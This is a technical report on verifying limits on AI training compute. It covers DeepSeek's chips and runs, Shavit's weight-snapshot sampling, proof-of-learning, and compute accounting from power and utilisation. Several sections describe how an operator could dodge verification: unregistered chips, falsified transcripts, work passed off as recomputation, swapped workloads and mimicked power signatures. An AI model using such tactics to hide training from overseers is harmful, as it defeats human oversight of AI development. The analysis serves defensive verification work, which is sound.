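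The 10,000 H100s are the most sensitive part of the estimate, because the United States had barred their export to China since 2022. American officials suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorised H100s, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. NVIDIA has said only that the H800s DeepSeek declared for a later model, R1, were delivered before the export restrictions took effect. DeepSeek then acknowledged using A100s, an older type, to prepare for R1. High-Flyer had invested in 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restrictions, so the admission is not evidence of smuggling, but it does show that a list of the chips used for a declared run can omit those used to prepare for it.

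DeepSeek's engineers wrote that their training network could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints, just over two thousand GPUs were ultimately deployed". That figure covers one network, so it doesn't contradict an estimate of chips spread over several sites and shared with a hedge fund. Both numbers could be right, but no inspector has visited to check.

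### One run, a dozen or none

Fifty thousand chips would make 24 clusters the size of V3's. Allowing for the slow H20s, they have the speed of about 12. Suppose DeepSeek had all of them for the 54 days that V3's pre-training lasted, and kept them as busy as it kept the declared cluster:

| What the chips did for 54 days | Runs the size of V3 | Largest single run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 trained V3 and the rest did other work | 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
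| All trained, in separate runs | About 12 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| All worked on one run | None, but one much larger | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All served users or traded shares | None | None |

The third row is optimistic, because chips at separate sites and of different types are hard to combine. The last row is unlikely for an AI company, but DeepSeek does use the same type of chip for training and for serving users. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek serves V3 and R1 on H800s, using groups of 32 chips to process prompts and groups of 144 to generate answers. Each chip generating answers produces about 1,850 tokens a second, which is only 14% of its peak speed, counting two operations per active parameter for each token. At that rate, the 2,048 training chips could instead have spent the 54 days generating about 18 trillion tokens of answers.

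The size of the holding still matters because it determines how much warning a verifier would have before a training run reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The declared cluster would take about 165 days to reach it, while the estimated holding would take 12 days at 40% utilisation.

### How developers divide their computing

How far a chip count overstates the largest run depends on the share of computing that goes to final training runs. For OpenAI in 2024, final runs made up about a tenth of R&D spending. Epoch AI started from press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, the last spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, which gives about $5 billion for R&D in 2024. With inference included, final runs made up about 7% of the total, so a count of all OpenAI's chips would have overstated them about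 fourteen times, and the largest single run by more.

That share is an estimate. The spending figures came from documents for investors that included a forecast for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the sample, Epoch used satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence to estimate that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Those ranges imply a total of between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours. An outsider who knows the building, the customer and the model may therefore still be unsure of the run's size by a factor of more than four.

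The division also differs between companies. OpenAI's split between R&D and inference was roughly even in 2025, while that of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was about 60 to 40, with $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI's figures.

The largest training run can shrink while the stock of chips grows. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in 2025, used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's projected R&D spending on computing rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. Epoch AI also estimated that the computing power available to OpenAI roughly quadrupled during 2025, so an analyst who tracked only the chips would have expected a much larger run.

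The same reasoning can be applied roughly to DeepSeek, whose estimated chips could supply about 215 million H100-hours in a year. If half of those went to R&D and a tenth of that half to final runs, final runs would get about 11 million chip-hours, enough for four runs like V3. If the final-run share were instead 22.6%, as Denain and Wu found at MiniMax, there would be enough for nearly nine. DeepSeek declared one run of that size in 2024. The estimate of its chips could be too high, most of the chips could have arrived late in the year, High-Flyer's trading could have used many of them, experiments could have taken an unusually large share, or DeepSeek could have trained something it never disclosed. A chip count gives no reason to prefer any of these explanations.

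Companies could settle such questions by publishing the split. DeepSeek has made no comparable offer, but Anthropic publishes the split for its own computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and promises that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor the figure.

### R1 and the price of reasoning

Even someone who knows a model's exact FLOP total can misjudge what the model can do. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, built by training V3 further to reason through problems. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming questions, software checked the final answers, and training strengthened whatever led to correct ones.

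*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a first version called R1-Zero. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The expanded version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the training used 512 H800s for 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours, which is 3.6% of what V3 took. The share of FLOP was probably lower, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text. At the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, R1-Zero needed roughly 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, at most about 2% of V3's total.

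The jump somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the starting score is the raw model's and the finished V3 already scored 39.2% on the same competition. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, R1-Zero scored 88.8%, barely above the finished V3's 88.5%. The improvement was concentrated in mathematics, science and code, and it depended on a base model that took far more compute to train. But those abilities are among the ones that worry people who want limits on training, and a verifier who tracked only the FLOP total would have seen it rise by a couple of per cent.

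R1 as released took 147,000 chip-hours in all to train, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek published this figure only with the *Nature* article in September 2025. CTV News notes that the January version did not contain it, and Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek withheld it because it would reveal a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek reported using 512 chips, a quarter of V3's cluster, for 12 days. If the figure is accurate, R1's training is no evidence of a hidden stock. However, this too is DeepSeek's own figure, and it excludes the trials with a smaller model on A100s.

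A limit on further training would have to be very low to cover a project like R1. MIRI's draft treaty sets one at 10^23 FLOP, and R1's whole programme probably used less than that.

### Distillation, better algorithms and longer answers

Once R1 existed, transferring its abilities to other models took even less compute. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples, most of them written with R1's help, to train six existing models from Alibaba and Meta, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues report that the resulting models reasoned better than the versions Alibaba and Meta had tuned themselves. Even if every sample had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens and the model saw each one three times, training a 32-billion-parameter model would take only 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in four weeks.

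The small model's total does not measure the computation used to train its teacher, and the teacher may belong to a competitor. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese company. Such copying leaves little trace in the copier's chip-hours, so a verifier would have to look for it in the rival's customer records.

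Better algorithms weaken the link more gradually. MIRI's authors assumed that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Patel and colleagues cite estimates of fourfold, and add that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a figure closer to tenfold. If these rates held for the two years after V3's release, the same 2,048 chips could now train a model as capable as V3 in six days at the threefold rate, three and a half days at fourfold, or half a day at tenfold. The rates are rough averages over many models, and nobody knows how evenly they apply.

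The last way around a training limit is to improve a model's performance by using more computation at inference, when it answers questions. R1-Zero scored 86.7% on the mathematics competition when the researchers let it answer each question 16 times and took the most common answer. It had also learned during training to write longer chains of reasoning, up to thousands of tokens per question. Even an accurate total of training computation would leave out the inference that both methods use.

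A chip count has an advantage here because inference needs chips just as training does, so a cap on chips limits how many copies of a model an operator can run and how long each can reason. The limit is loose, though. A 10,000-token answer from R1 takes roughly 7 × 10^14 FLOP, less than a second of one H100's peak speed, so even an owner with few chips can use very long reasoning on a few important questions.

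### DeepSeek and Huawei in late 2026

By 2026 DeepSeek's flagship, V4, had 1.6 trillion parameters. As with V3, estimating its training computation also requires the number of parameters active for each token and the number of training tokens.

The type of chip is also changing. In June 2026 a team led by Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, said it had carried out post-training, the stage after the main training run, on the 1.6-trillion-parameter model. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that the Shenzhen government attributed the work to a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. A 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation the cluster would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day and 8 × 10^23 in a month, so the chip count is compatible with either a brief adjustment or a run using a quarter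 of the compute of V3's entire training. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) adds that Chinese chips do well at inference but still struggle with training.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. The company is also helping to design Huawei's future chips, as The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* reports. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in November a Chinese newspaper, citing industry sources, wrote that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei hardware. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek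 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the chip as the Ascend 950 and expects the training in 2027. These plans are reported second-hand, and the chips are still unproven on a run of that size.

If the plans succeed, outsiders will know even less than they did about V3. The estimate of 50,000 chips, whatever its faults, concerned products of NVIDIA, an American company that publishes its chips' speeds, reports its sales and answers to American export officials. NVIDIA could at least confirm when it had delivered the H800s. For Ascend chips, a foreign analyst would have to estimate Huawei's production, then how many chips went to DeepSeek and how fast they run in practice. If DeepSeek publishes V5's weights, anyone will be able to measure the model's size and test its abilities, but outsiders will still have to rely on the company's own account for the number of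 training tokens, the chip-hours and the failed attempts.

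## Weight snapshots from a random sample of chips

An inspector could not have settled the argument about DeepSeek's training runs by examining its chips, because a chip keeps no lasting record of the work it has done. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that each chip occasionally save evidence of the model in its memory. (Chinchilla is a language model that took 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP to train.) Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and check the saved evidence against the training runs the operator had declared. Shavit wanted the system to work even against a government that would cheat if it expected to get away with it.

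### From a snapshot to a training transcript

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and put one on each chip. Every training step changes every shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the shard to storage that the operator controls. It would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. Nobody can recover the weights from the hash. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load other weights into memory just before a snapshot.

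Chips in a training run work in sync, so when one saves a snapshot, the others may have to wait. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as infrequent as the inspections allow, and assumes each chip saves one every ten days on average.

The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, which contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the model processed it, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at intervals. The verifier at first receives only hashes of these items. This keeps the operator's secrets private but lets the verifier detect any later change to the transcript.

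The verifier then picks chips at random from a register of all the chips the operator owns. An inspector visits them, or the operator sends the servers to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave physical damage that is very hard to hide.

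For each hash the inspector finds, the operator has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so the verifier re-executes only a few short segments. For each segment, it starts from a declared checkpoint, applies the declared data, and tests whether the result is close to the next checkpoint or to the snapshot itself. This re-execution happens on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have examined and that has no outside connection. The operator loads the real weights, data and code onto the cluster, which confirms that they match the hashes, and the verifier learns only whether the transcript passed.

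Once a transcript has passed, the cluster can calculate the FLOP from the model's size and the number of training tokens. The transcript must also begin with random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a declared seed, so an operator can't present the last three days of a long run as a new short one. Operators would need transcripts for small runs too, because a shard from a small run looks the same as one from a large run.

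### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that holds a snapshot from a forbidden run. Shavit's formula gives the size of the sample:

s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (T_m ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
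| q | Chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence | To be calculated |
| H | Limit on training computation | 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | FLOP one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100 at full 16-bit speed) |
| C | All the chips the operator has | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run in days | 30 |
| T_m | Length of the monitoring period in days | 30 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

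The limit in the example is the computation used to train PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. H divided by a is about 29,600 chip-days, so the operator needs at least 988 chips for 30 days, or 0.99% of its chips. The last part of the formula for q is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot in that time, which is 95% with an average of three per month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.94% chance of holding evidence, and the verifier has to inspect 245 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one that does. This requires about 2,980 inspections a year.

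The number falls as the limit rises, because a larger run leaves evidence on more chips:

| Limit on training (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10^23 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10^24 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | Too few chips for a one-year run | 60 | 6,020 |

A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy more than 4,000 of the operator's 100,000 chips for a year, so five inspections a month are enough to catch it.

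These figures depend on which runs the verifier wants to catch and how reliably. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped at the limit. The formula therefore gives a 90% chance of catching runs of at least twice the limit, here 5.12 × 10^24 FLOP. To have the same chance of catching runs that just reach the limit, a verifier has to set H to half the limit, which doubles the number of inspections. Raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% also doubles it.

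Assuming full 16-bit speed is mostly cautious, because no run achieves it. At 40% utilisation, the same training would need two and a half times as many chips, and 97 inspections a month would be enough. But an operator who trained in 8-bit numbers could in theory use half as many chips as at full 16-bit speed, and the verifier would then need 490 inspections a month.

An operator gains little by changing how many chips a run uses and for how long. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each chip is less likely to be in any one month's sample, but inspectors take more samples before the run ends. Shavit calculated that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time is worse for the operator because it leaves evidence on more chips. The 29,600 chip-days in the example produce about 3,000 snapshots however the operator divides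 them. Those snapshots would be spread across about 940 chips if the run used 988 chips for 30 days, and about 2,800 if it used 29,600 chips for one day.

Companies could also pool their chips so that each contributes only a small share, especially if their government orders them to, so an international verifier would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For runs of about 10^25 FLOP, Shavit estimated 232,000 inspections a year on a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If one inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Epoch AI has since estimated a stock of 20.2 million frontier chips, which would take roughly 470 inspectors under the same assumptions. An agency of that size would be large, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

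### The part played by the chip count

The verifier needs a count of the chips, C, to calculate the sample size, and draws the sample from the serial numbers in the register. Sampling also tests the register, because an operator that has secretly sold a chip can't produce it when an inspector asks for it.

Chips that are not in the register never enter the sample. If the operator in the example secretly bought 988 extra chips and trained only on those, inspectors could examine all 100,000 registered chips and find nothing. If the operator did only half the work on unregistered chips, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to 68%. Shavit therefore proposes that governments track every chip from the factory to its final owner, as in the registers that American officials are considering.

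The chip count shows only that the operator could have broken the limit. The only evidence of whether it did comes from the snapshots and the transcripts behind them, and that evidence is only as reliable as the test that separates true transcripts from false ones.

### Proof-of-learning and its weaknesses

Shavit took the idea of re-executing segments from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which introduced it for other uses. A company whose model had been stolen could show that it had done the training, and a developer who paid strangers to do part of a training run could check their work. In both cases, the cheat wants to avoid the computation that training requires. Jia and colleagues argued that constructing a false record by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computation as training, so the cheat would gain nothing.

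The argument covered only some ways of cheating. Shavit cites two 2022 studies that showed that false records could pass the original checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that a later study found "systemic vulnerabilities" in the method, and that fixing them would require a better theoretical understanding of how training works.

A treaty verifier also has a harder problem than the one Jia and colleagues set out to solve. The operator has already done the forbidden training, knows its true history, and may be willing to use as much computation again to disguise it. It is therefore not enough to show that faking a transcript takes as much computation as training. Shavit defined this problem as "proof-of-training-transcript" and left it unsolved.

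*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) made the main attempt at a repair a few months later. It proposed taking away the operator's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or data order. The operator hashes the whole dataset, and the hash determines both the initial weights and the order of the training data. Changing a single character in the dataset produces a different order. To find a false dataset that leads to the weights it already has, an operator would have to use trial and error, which Choi and colleagues argue is impractical.

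Choi and colleagues also found a cheap test for whether a checkpoint came from the declared data. A model does slightly better on text it has just processed than on similar text it has never seen:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the text being tested

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. The team retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 8.8 billion tokens. Memorisation of each portion of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had processed it, and invented checkpoints lacked this peak. The effect was stronger in larger models, although the largest had only a billion parameters, and weaker near the end of training. Testing 1% of the data in each segment would take 1.3% as much computation as the original run.

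The memorisation test can't detect data that the operator never declared, which is the more serious problem for a limit on FLOP. When the researchers secretly trained on extra data in one segment, the test missed it. But the weights had changed by an unusual amount, and re-executing that segment exposed the difference.

Re-execution takes a lot of compute, so the verifier has to choose segments well. If 100 of a transcript's 1,000 segments are false, re-executing 22 at random gives a 90% chance of catching at least one and uses 2.2% of the run's compute. If only one is false, the verifier would have to re-execute 900 for the same chance. Clues such as the size of the change in the weights help the verifier choose, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would go unnoticed. They describe their methods as an opening proposal and offer no proof of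 security.

The repair also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training, so the operator cannot fix the order of the data beforehand. This limitation matters more now than in 2023. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, so the repair would not have covered the stage that most improved the model's mathematical ability.

### Repeating a training run exactly

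Shavit expected that nobody could repeat a training run exactly, even with the same data and settings. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions matters. Rounded to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary. *Hawkeye* (2026), which is about reproducing such differences, notes that results can vary even on the same hardware if the chip schedules the work differently. A verifier therefore has to accept results that are close enough, and a cheater can try to keep deviations small enough to be accepted.

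Differences between repeated runs have become less of an obstacle. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training software that fixes the order of the additions and gives identical results each time, with little loss of speed. DeepSeek, a frontier developer, built it because engineers find faults more easily when they can repeat a run, but it is also part of what a verifier would need.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further by making a training run repeatable on different kinds of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 H100s for about a month. It published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every hundred steps. Anyone with a suitable computer can replay a step and check that the result matches the published record to the last digit. The strict ordering of operations made training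 take about five times as long as it would with ordinary optimised software. A 90-day frontier run would take 450 days on the same chips, which no developer would accept.

If the trusted cluster has the same type of chip as the operator, a verifier may need results to agree only on that type. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang put the overhead of this narrower kind of repeatability at 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. They warn that the overhead would be considerably higher for one common way of dividing a model among chips until somebody writes new software for it.

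Exact repetition makes an honest transcript easy to confirm and leaves much less room for small falsifications, but it does not show that no other transcript could have produced the same snapshot. Open-1B's public record also does not show what else Gensyn's chips have done. Shavit points out that publishing transcripts voluntarily does not prove that a company trained nothing else. To establish that, inspectors need snapshots from chips that the company did not choose.

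Researchers are also trying to detect false records earlier or do without the trusted cluster. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor repeats training steps during the run and raises an alarm if the resulting model differs from the operator's by more than chance would explain. Early detection matters because the operator can copy the finished weights long before a monthly inspection.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, could replace the trusted cluster. Shavit rejected them as far too slow, and Baker and colleagues later estimated that they would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues believe that a different design, which proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation, could bring the added cost for the operator down to 2–10%. They expect a working prototype to take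 about three years. The design still has 13 open problems, and their estimate does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves only how a saved model performs on a test that the auditor chooses, not how the developer trained it.

No government could adopt the whole system today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that saving weights on chips was one to five years away and that a method for checking the transcripts was one to three years away. It added that "robustness to adversaries is unclear" and that certainty about a transcript might be impossible. Advances in 2026 have made honest training easier to check, but there has been little progress since Shavit's work on catching a determined and well-funded liar.

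Incomplete methods could still deter some cheats. The operator has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the verifier will run, and the verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with its own methods. An operator that could pass every published test would still risk being caught by a secret one.

### Chips and runs outside the system

Logging works only on chips with suitable firmware and hardware to protect it. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, that many lacked the necessary features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. These unmonitored chips determine the minimum size of run that the system can reliably detect, and that minimum will fall only as old chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

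Chips that do other work are harder to check. A climate simulation has no weights to save, and the firmware has no simple way to distinguish it from training. Until somebody finds one, Shavit accepts that some chips will have to be exempt. The guarantee then covers only the chips that the operator lets the verifier monitor, and the verifier has to bargain for a larger share over time. Inference is less of a problem, because the weights stay the same and a verifier could check the declared model by reproducing some of its answers.

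Small runs go undetected because the sample needed to find them is too large. For a limit of 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's draft sets for further training of existing models, the formula requires about 76,000 inspections a year for an operator with 100,000 chips. Sampling then has little advantage over inspecting nearly all the chips. Shavit also excludes personal computers on principle, because monitoring them would mean watching what private citizens do at home.

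The design also depends on the chipmaker. Chipmakers can control what their hardware does after they have sold it. NVIDIA, for example, used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. But a chipmaker that sided with the operator could write firmware that appears to save snapshots but secretly skips them. China would have reason to worry about this with NVIDIA's chips, and the United States with Huawei's. Shavit suggests that chipmakers use openly published designs for the security parts, so that both sides can look for hidden functions. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the finished chips match the design. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, developing new chips that rival governments could trust for this purpose would realistically take six to ten years.

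## Accounting for every chip-hour in a declared data centre

Weight snapshots depend on firmware that both sides trust, and chips with such firmware may take years to develop. Baker and colleagues describe a method that works from outside the chips, so a verifier could add it to existing data centres. In compute accounting, the verifier estimates how much computing a declared data centre did, subtracts the declared work it has been able to confirm, and checks whether the remainder could hold a forbidden training run:

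available chip-hours − chip-hours explained by confirmed work = unexplained chip-hours

The term used to mean only an estimate of how much computing a cloud customer had consumed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposed that cloud companies check claims of this kind. Baker and colleagues added the comparison with declared work. They account for computing rather than other ingredients of AI because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

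The first term is the easiest to establish. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year. An electricity meter on each server's power supply can show when the server was active, and seals and cameras can protect the meter.

The second term is much harder to verify. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work took place, for example by re-executing parts of it, and that the operator has not declared the same work twice. It must then convert that work from FLOP into chip-hours. The conversion depends on utilisation, which according to Baker and colleagues ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

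### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

Engineers measure utilisation as a fraction of the chips' peak rate, in two ways. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones.

Most of the repetition comes from recomputation, which means discarding intermediate results to save memory and calculating them again later. If the software repeats the whole forward pass (the model's first run through the text), the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so an HFU of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30%.

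Much of this repetition is avoidable. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) repeated only the steps whose results take up a lot of memory but need few operations to compute. For a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this saved 70% of the memory for intermediate results and added only 2.7% to the FLOP. Combined with another memory-saving technique, the method raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s from 42.1% to 54.2%.

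An operator can attribute extra operations to recomputation. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. Both figures could be accurate. Repeating the entire forward pass once would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10^25, so the operator would still have to explain 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. An operator that had recomputed almost nothing could have used nearly all of the extra 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty, for a secret run.

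Some of the gap has innocent causes that no operator can remove completely. Chips multiply large tables of numbers in fixed-size blocks and fill any incomplete blocks with zeros. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) measured this padding on two types of NVIDIA chip. For large tables whose dimensions suited the chips, it added 2–3% to the operations on average and about 9% at most.

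### Assuming efficient execution

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to do the accounting. In the simplest, the verifier counts active chip-hours and assumes that the operator did its declared work efficiently:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed MFU)

A cautious verifier assumes a high MFU, because the declared work then accounts for fewer chip-hours. The two results for the 530-billion-parameter model were MFUs of 42.1% and 54.2%. If the verifier accepted the lower figure from an operator that secretly achieved the higher one, the declared training would need only 78% of the chip-hours attributed to it. The operator could use the other 22% for something else.

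The best published result for a similar model on similar chips can serve as a benchmark. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's training software reached 368 trillion FLOP/s per H100 on DeepSeek-V3, about 37% of the 16-bit peak. The usual rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's pre-training, which would take 2.48 million chip-hours at that speed. DeepSeek declared 2.66 million chip-hours, so pre-training would account for 93% of them. At the same speed, the remaining 180,000 or so could provide about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is too little to pre-train a second V3.

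But DeepSeek's engineers also published utilisation figures that imply 3.7 or 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on how they counted one step. With either total, the declared work would account for more than 100% of the chip-hours. The verifier therefore has to count operations the same way for the benchmark and the declared run, or the difference could hide a secret run or falsely suggest one.

The verifier also needs to check the chips' peak rate, because a chipmaker from the operator's country might understate it. The verifier could compare the chips with known ones, or open a few and scan their circuits. Secret software improvements would be harder to detect. If the operator's software is more efficient than any published benchmark, the operator gains chip-hours that the verifier doesn't know about.

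### Estimating operations from power

The second method avoids the assumption about efficiency. The verifier measures the chips' power draw and estimates how many operations that energy paid for:

total hardware FLOP = ∫ power × FLOP per joule dt

hardware FLOP explained = declared model FLOP × allowed ratio of HFU to MFU

The ratio sets how much recomputation the verifier allows for. The strictest value, 1, allows for none, while 1.33 allows for repeating the whole forward pass.

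The verifier's cap on the recomputation ratio greatly affects how much work an operator could hide. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100-class chips perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. If the verifier allows a ratio of 1.33 but the operator needs only 1.03, the operator could hide almost 3 × 10^26 FLOP of other work by declaring it as recomputation. With a cap of 1.05, it could still hide 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

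A tight cap would not hinder inference, which has no backward pass and so little reason to recompute anything. For training, Baker and colleagues warn that a cap of exactly 1 would make the process much less efficient, because storing every intermediate result is often impractical. For the same reason, a verifier can't combine the strictest version of this method with the strictest version of the first. Together they would require the operator to train as fast as possible without the recomputation that the fastest set-up may need.

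The number of operations per joule is also uncertain. It depends on the number format, the distance data travel from memory, the chip's clock speed, the cooling and the values of the numbers. Baker and colleagues mention that throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

A power reading may therefore fit several workloads, and an operator can exploit this ambiguity. Suppose the reading from one server fits either 100 units of training or 200 of inference, and the reading from another fits either 200 units of training or 100 of inference. The operator declares 100 units of training on the first server and 100 of inference on the second, but actually does 200 of inference on the first and 200 of training on the second. It can produce all the work it declared and has done an equal amount in secret. Baker and colleagues propose rejecting any declaration that assigns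 work to servers so inefficiently.

### Matching physical signatures

In the third method, the verifier again counts chip-hours but accepts an hour only if the chip's physical signature, such as its pattern of power draw or data traffic over time, matches a confirmed workload. This method penalises inefficient operators less, because the verifier can account for every hour of a slow job as long as the signature matches.

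To learn what pattern to expect, the verifier could run the declared workload on similar chips in a cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. They would watch the operator run its usual permitted workloads, record the measurements, and then compare later readings with that record without seeing the code. If the pattern changed, they would ask to see the code again. That should suit a company that serves the same model for months, but inspectors would have to keep rechecking the code of researchers who change it every day.

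Baker and colleagues suggest that an operator might also run a workload in fewer chip-hours and imitate the workload's normal signature while doing something else, but they leave open how practical this would be. They suggest using signatures alongside the first method, since a secret software improvement that raises MFU above the benchmark may also change the power draw.

### What an unexplained 5% can hold

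Whatever accounting method the verifier uses, some computing will remain unexplained. If the verifier can explain 95% of a year's computing on a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips at 40% utilisation, the other 5% still comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, six times the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

The share that a verifier can afford to leave unexplained depends on the limit and the size of the stock:

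tolerable share = FLOP limit ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

| H100-class chips | Computing in a year at 40% utilisation | Tolerable share for a limit of 10^25 FLOP | Tolerable share for a limit of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 79% | Cannot reach the limit |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 7.9% | Cannot reach the limit |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0.79% | 79% |
| 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 0.079% | 7.9% |
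| 20.2 million | 2.5 × 10^29 | 0.004% | 0.39% |

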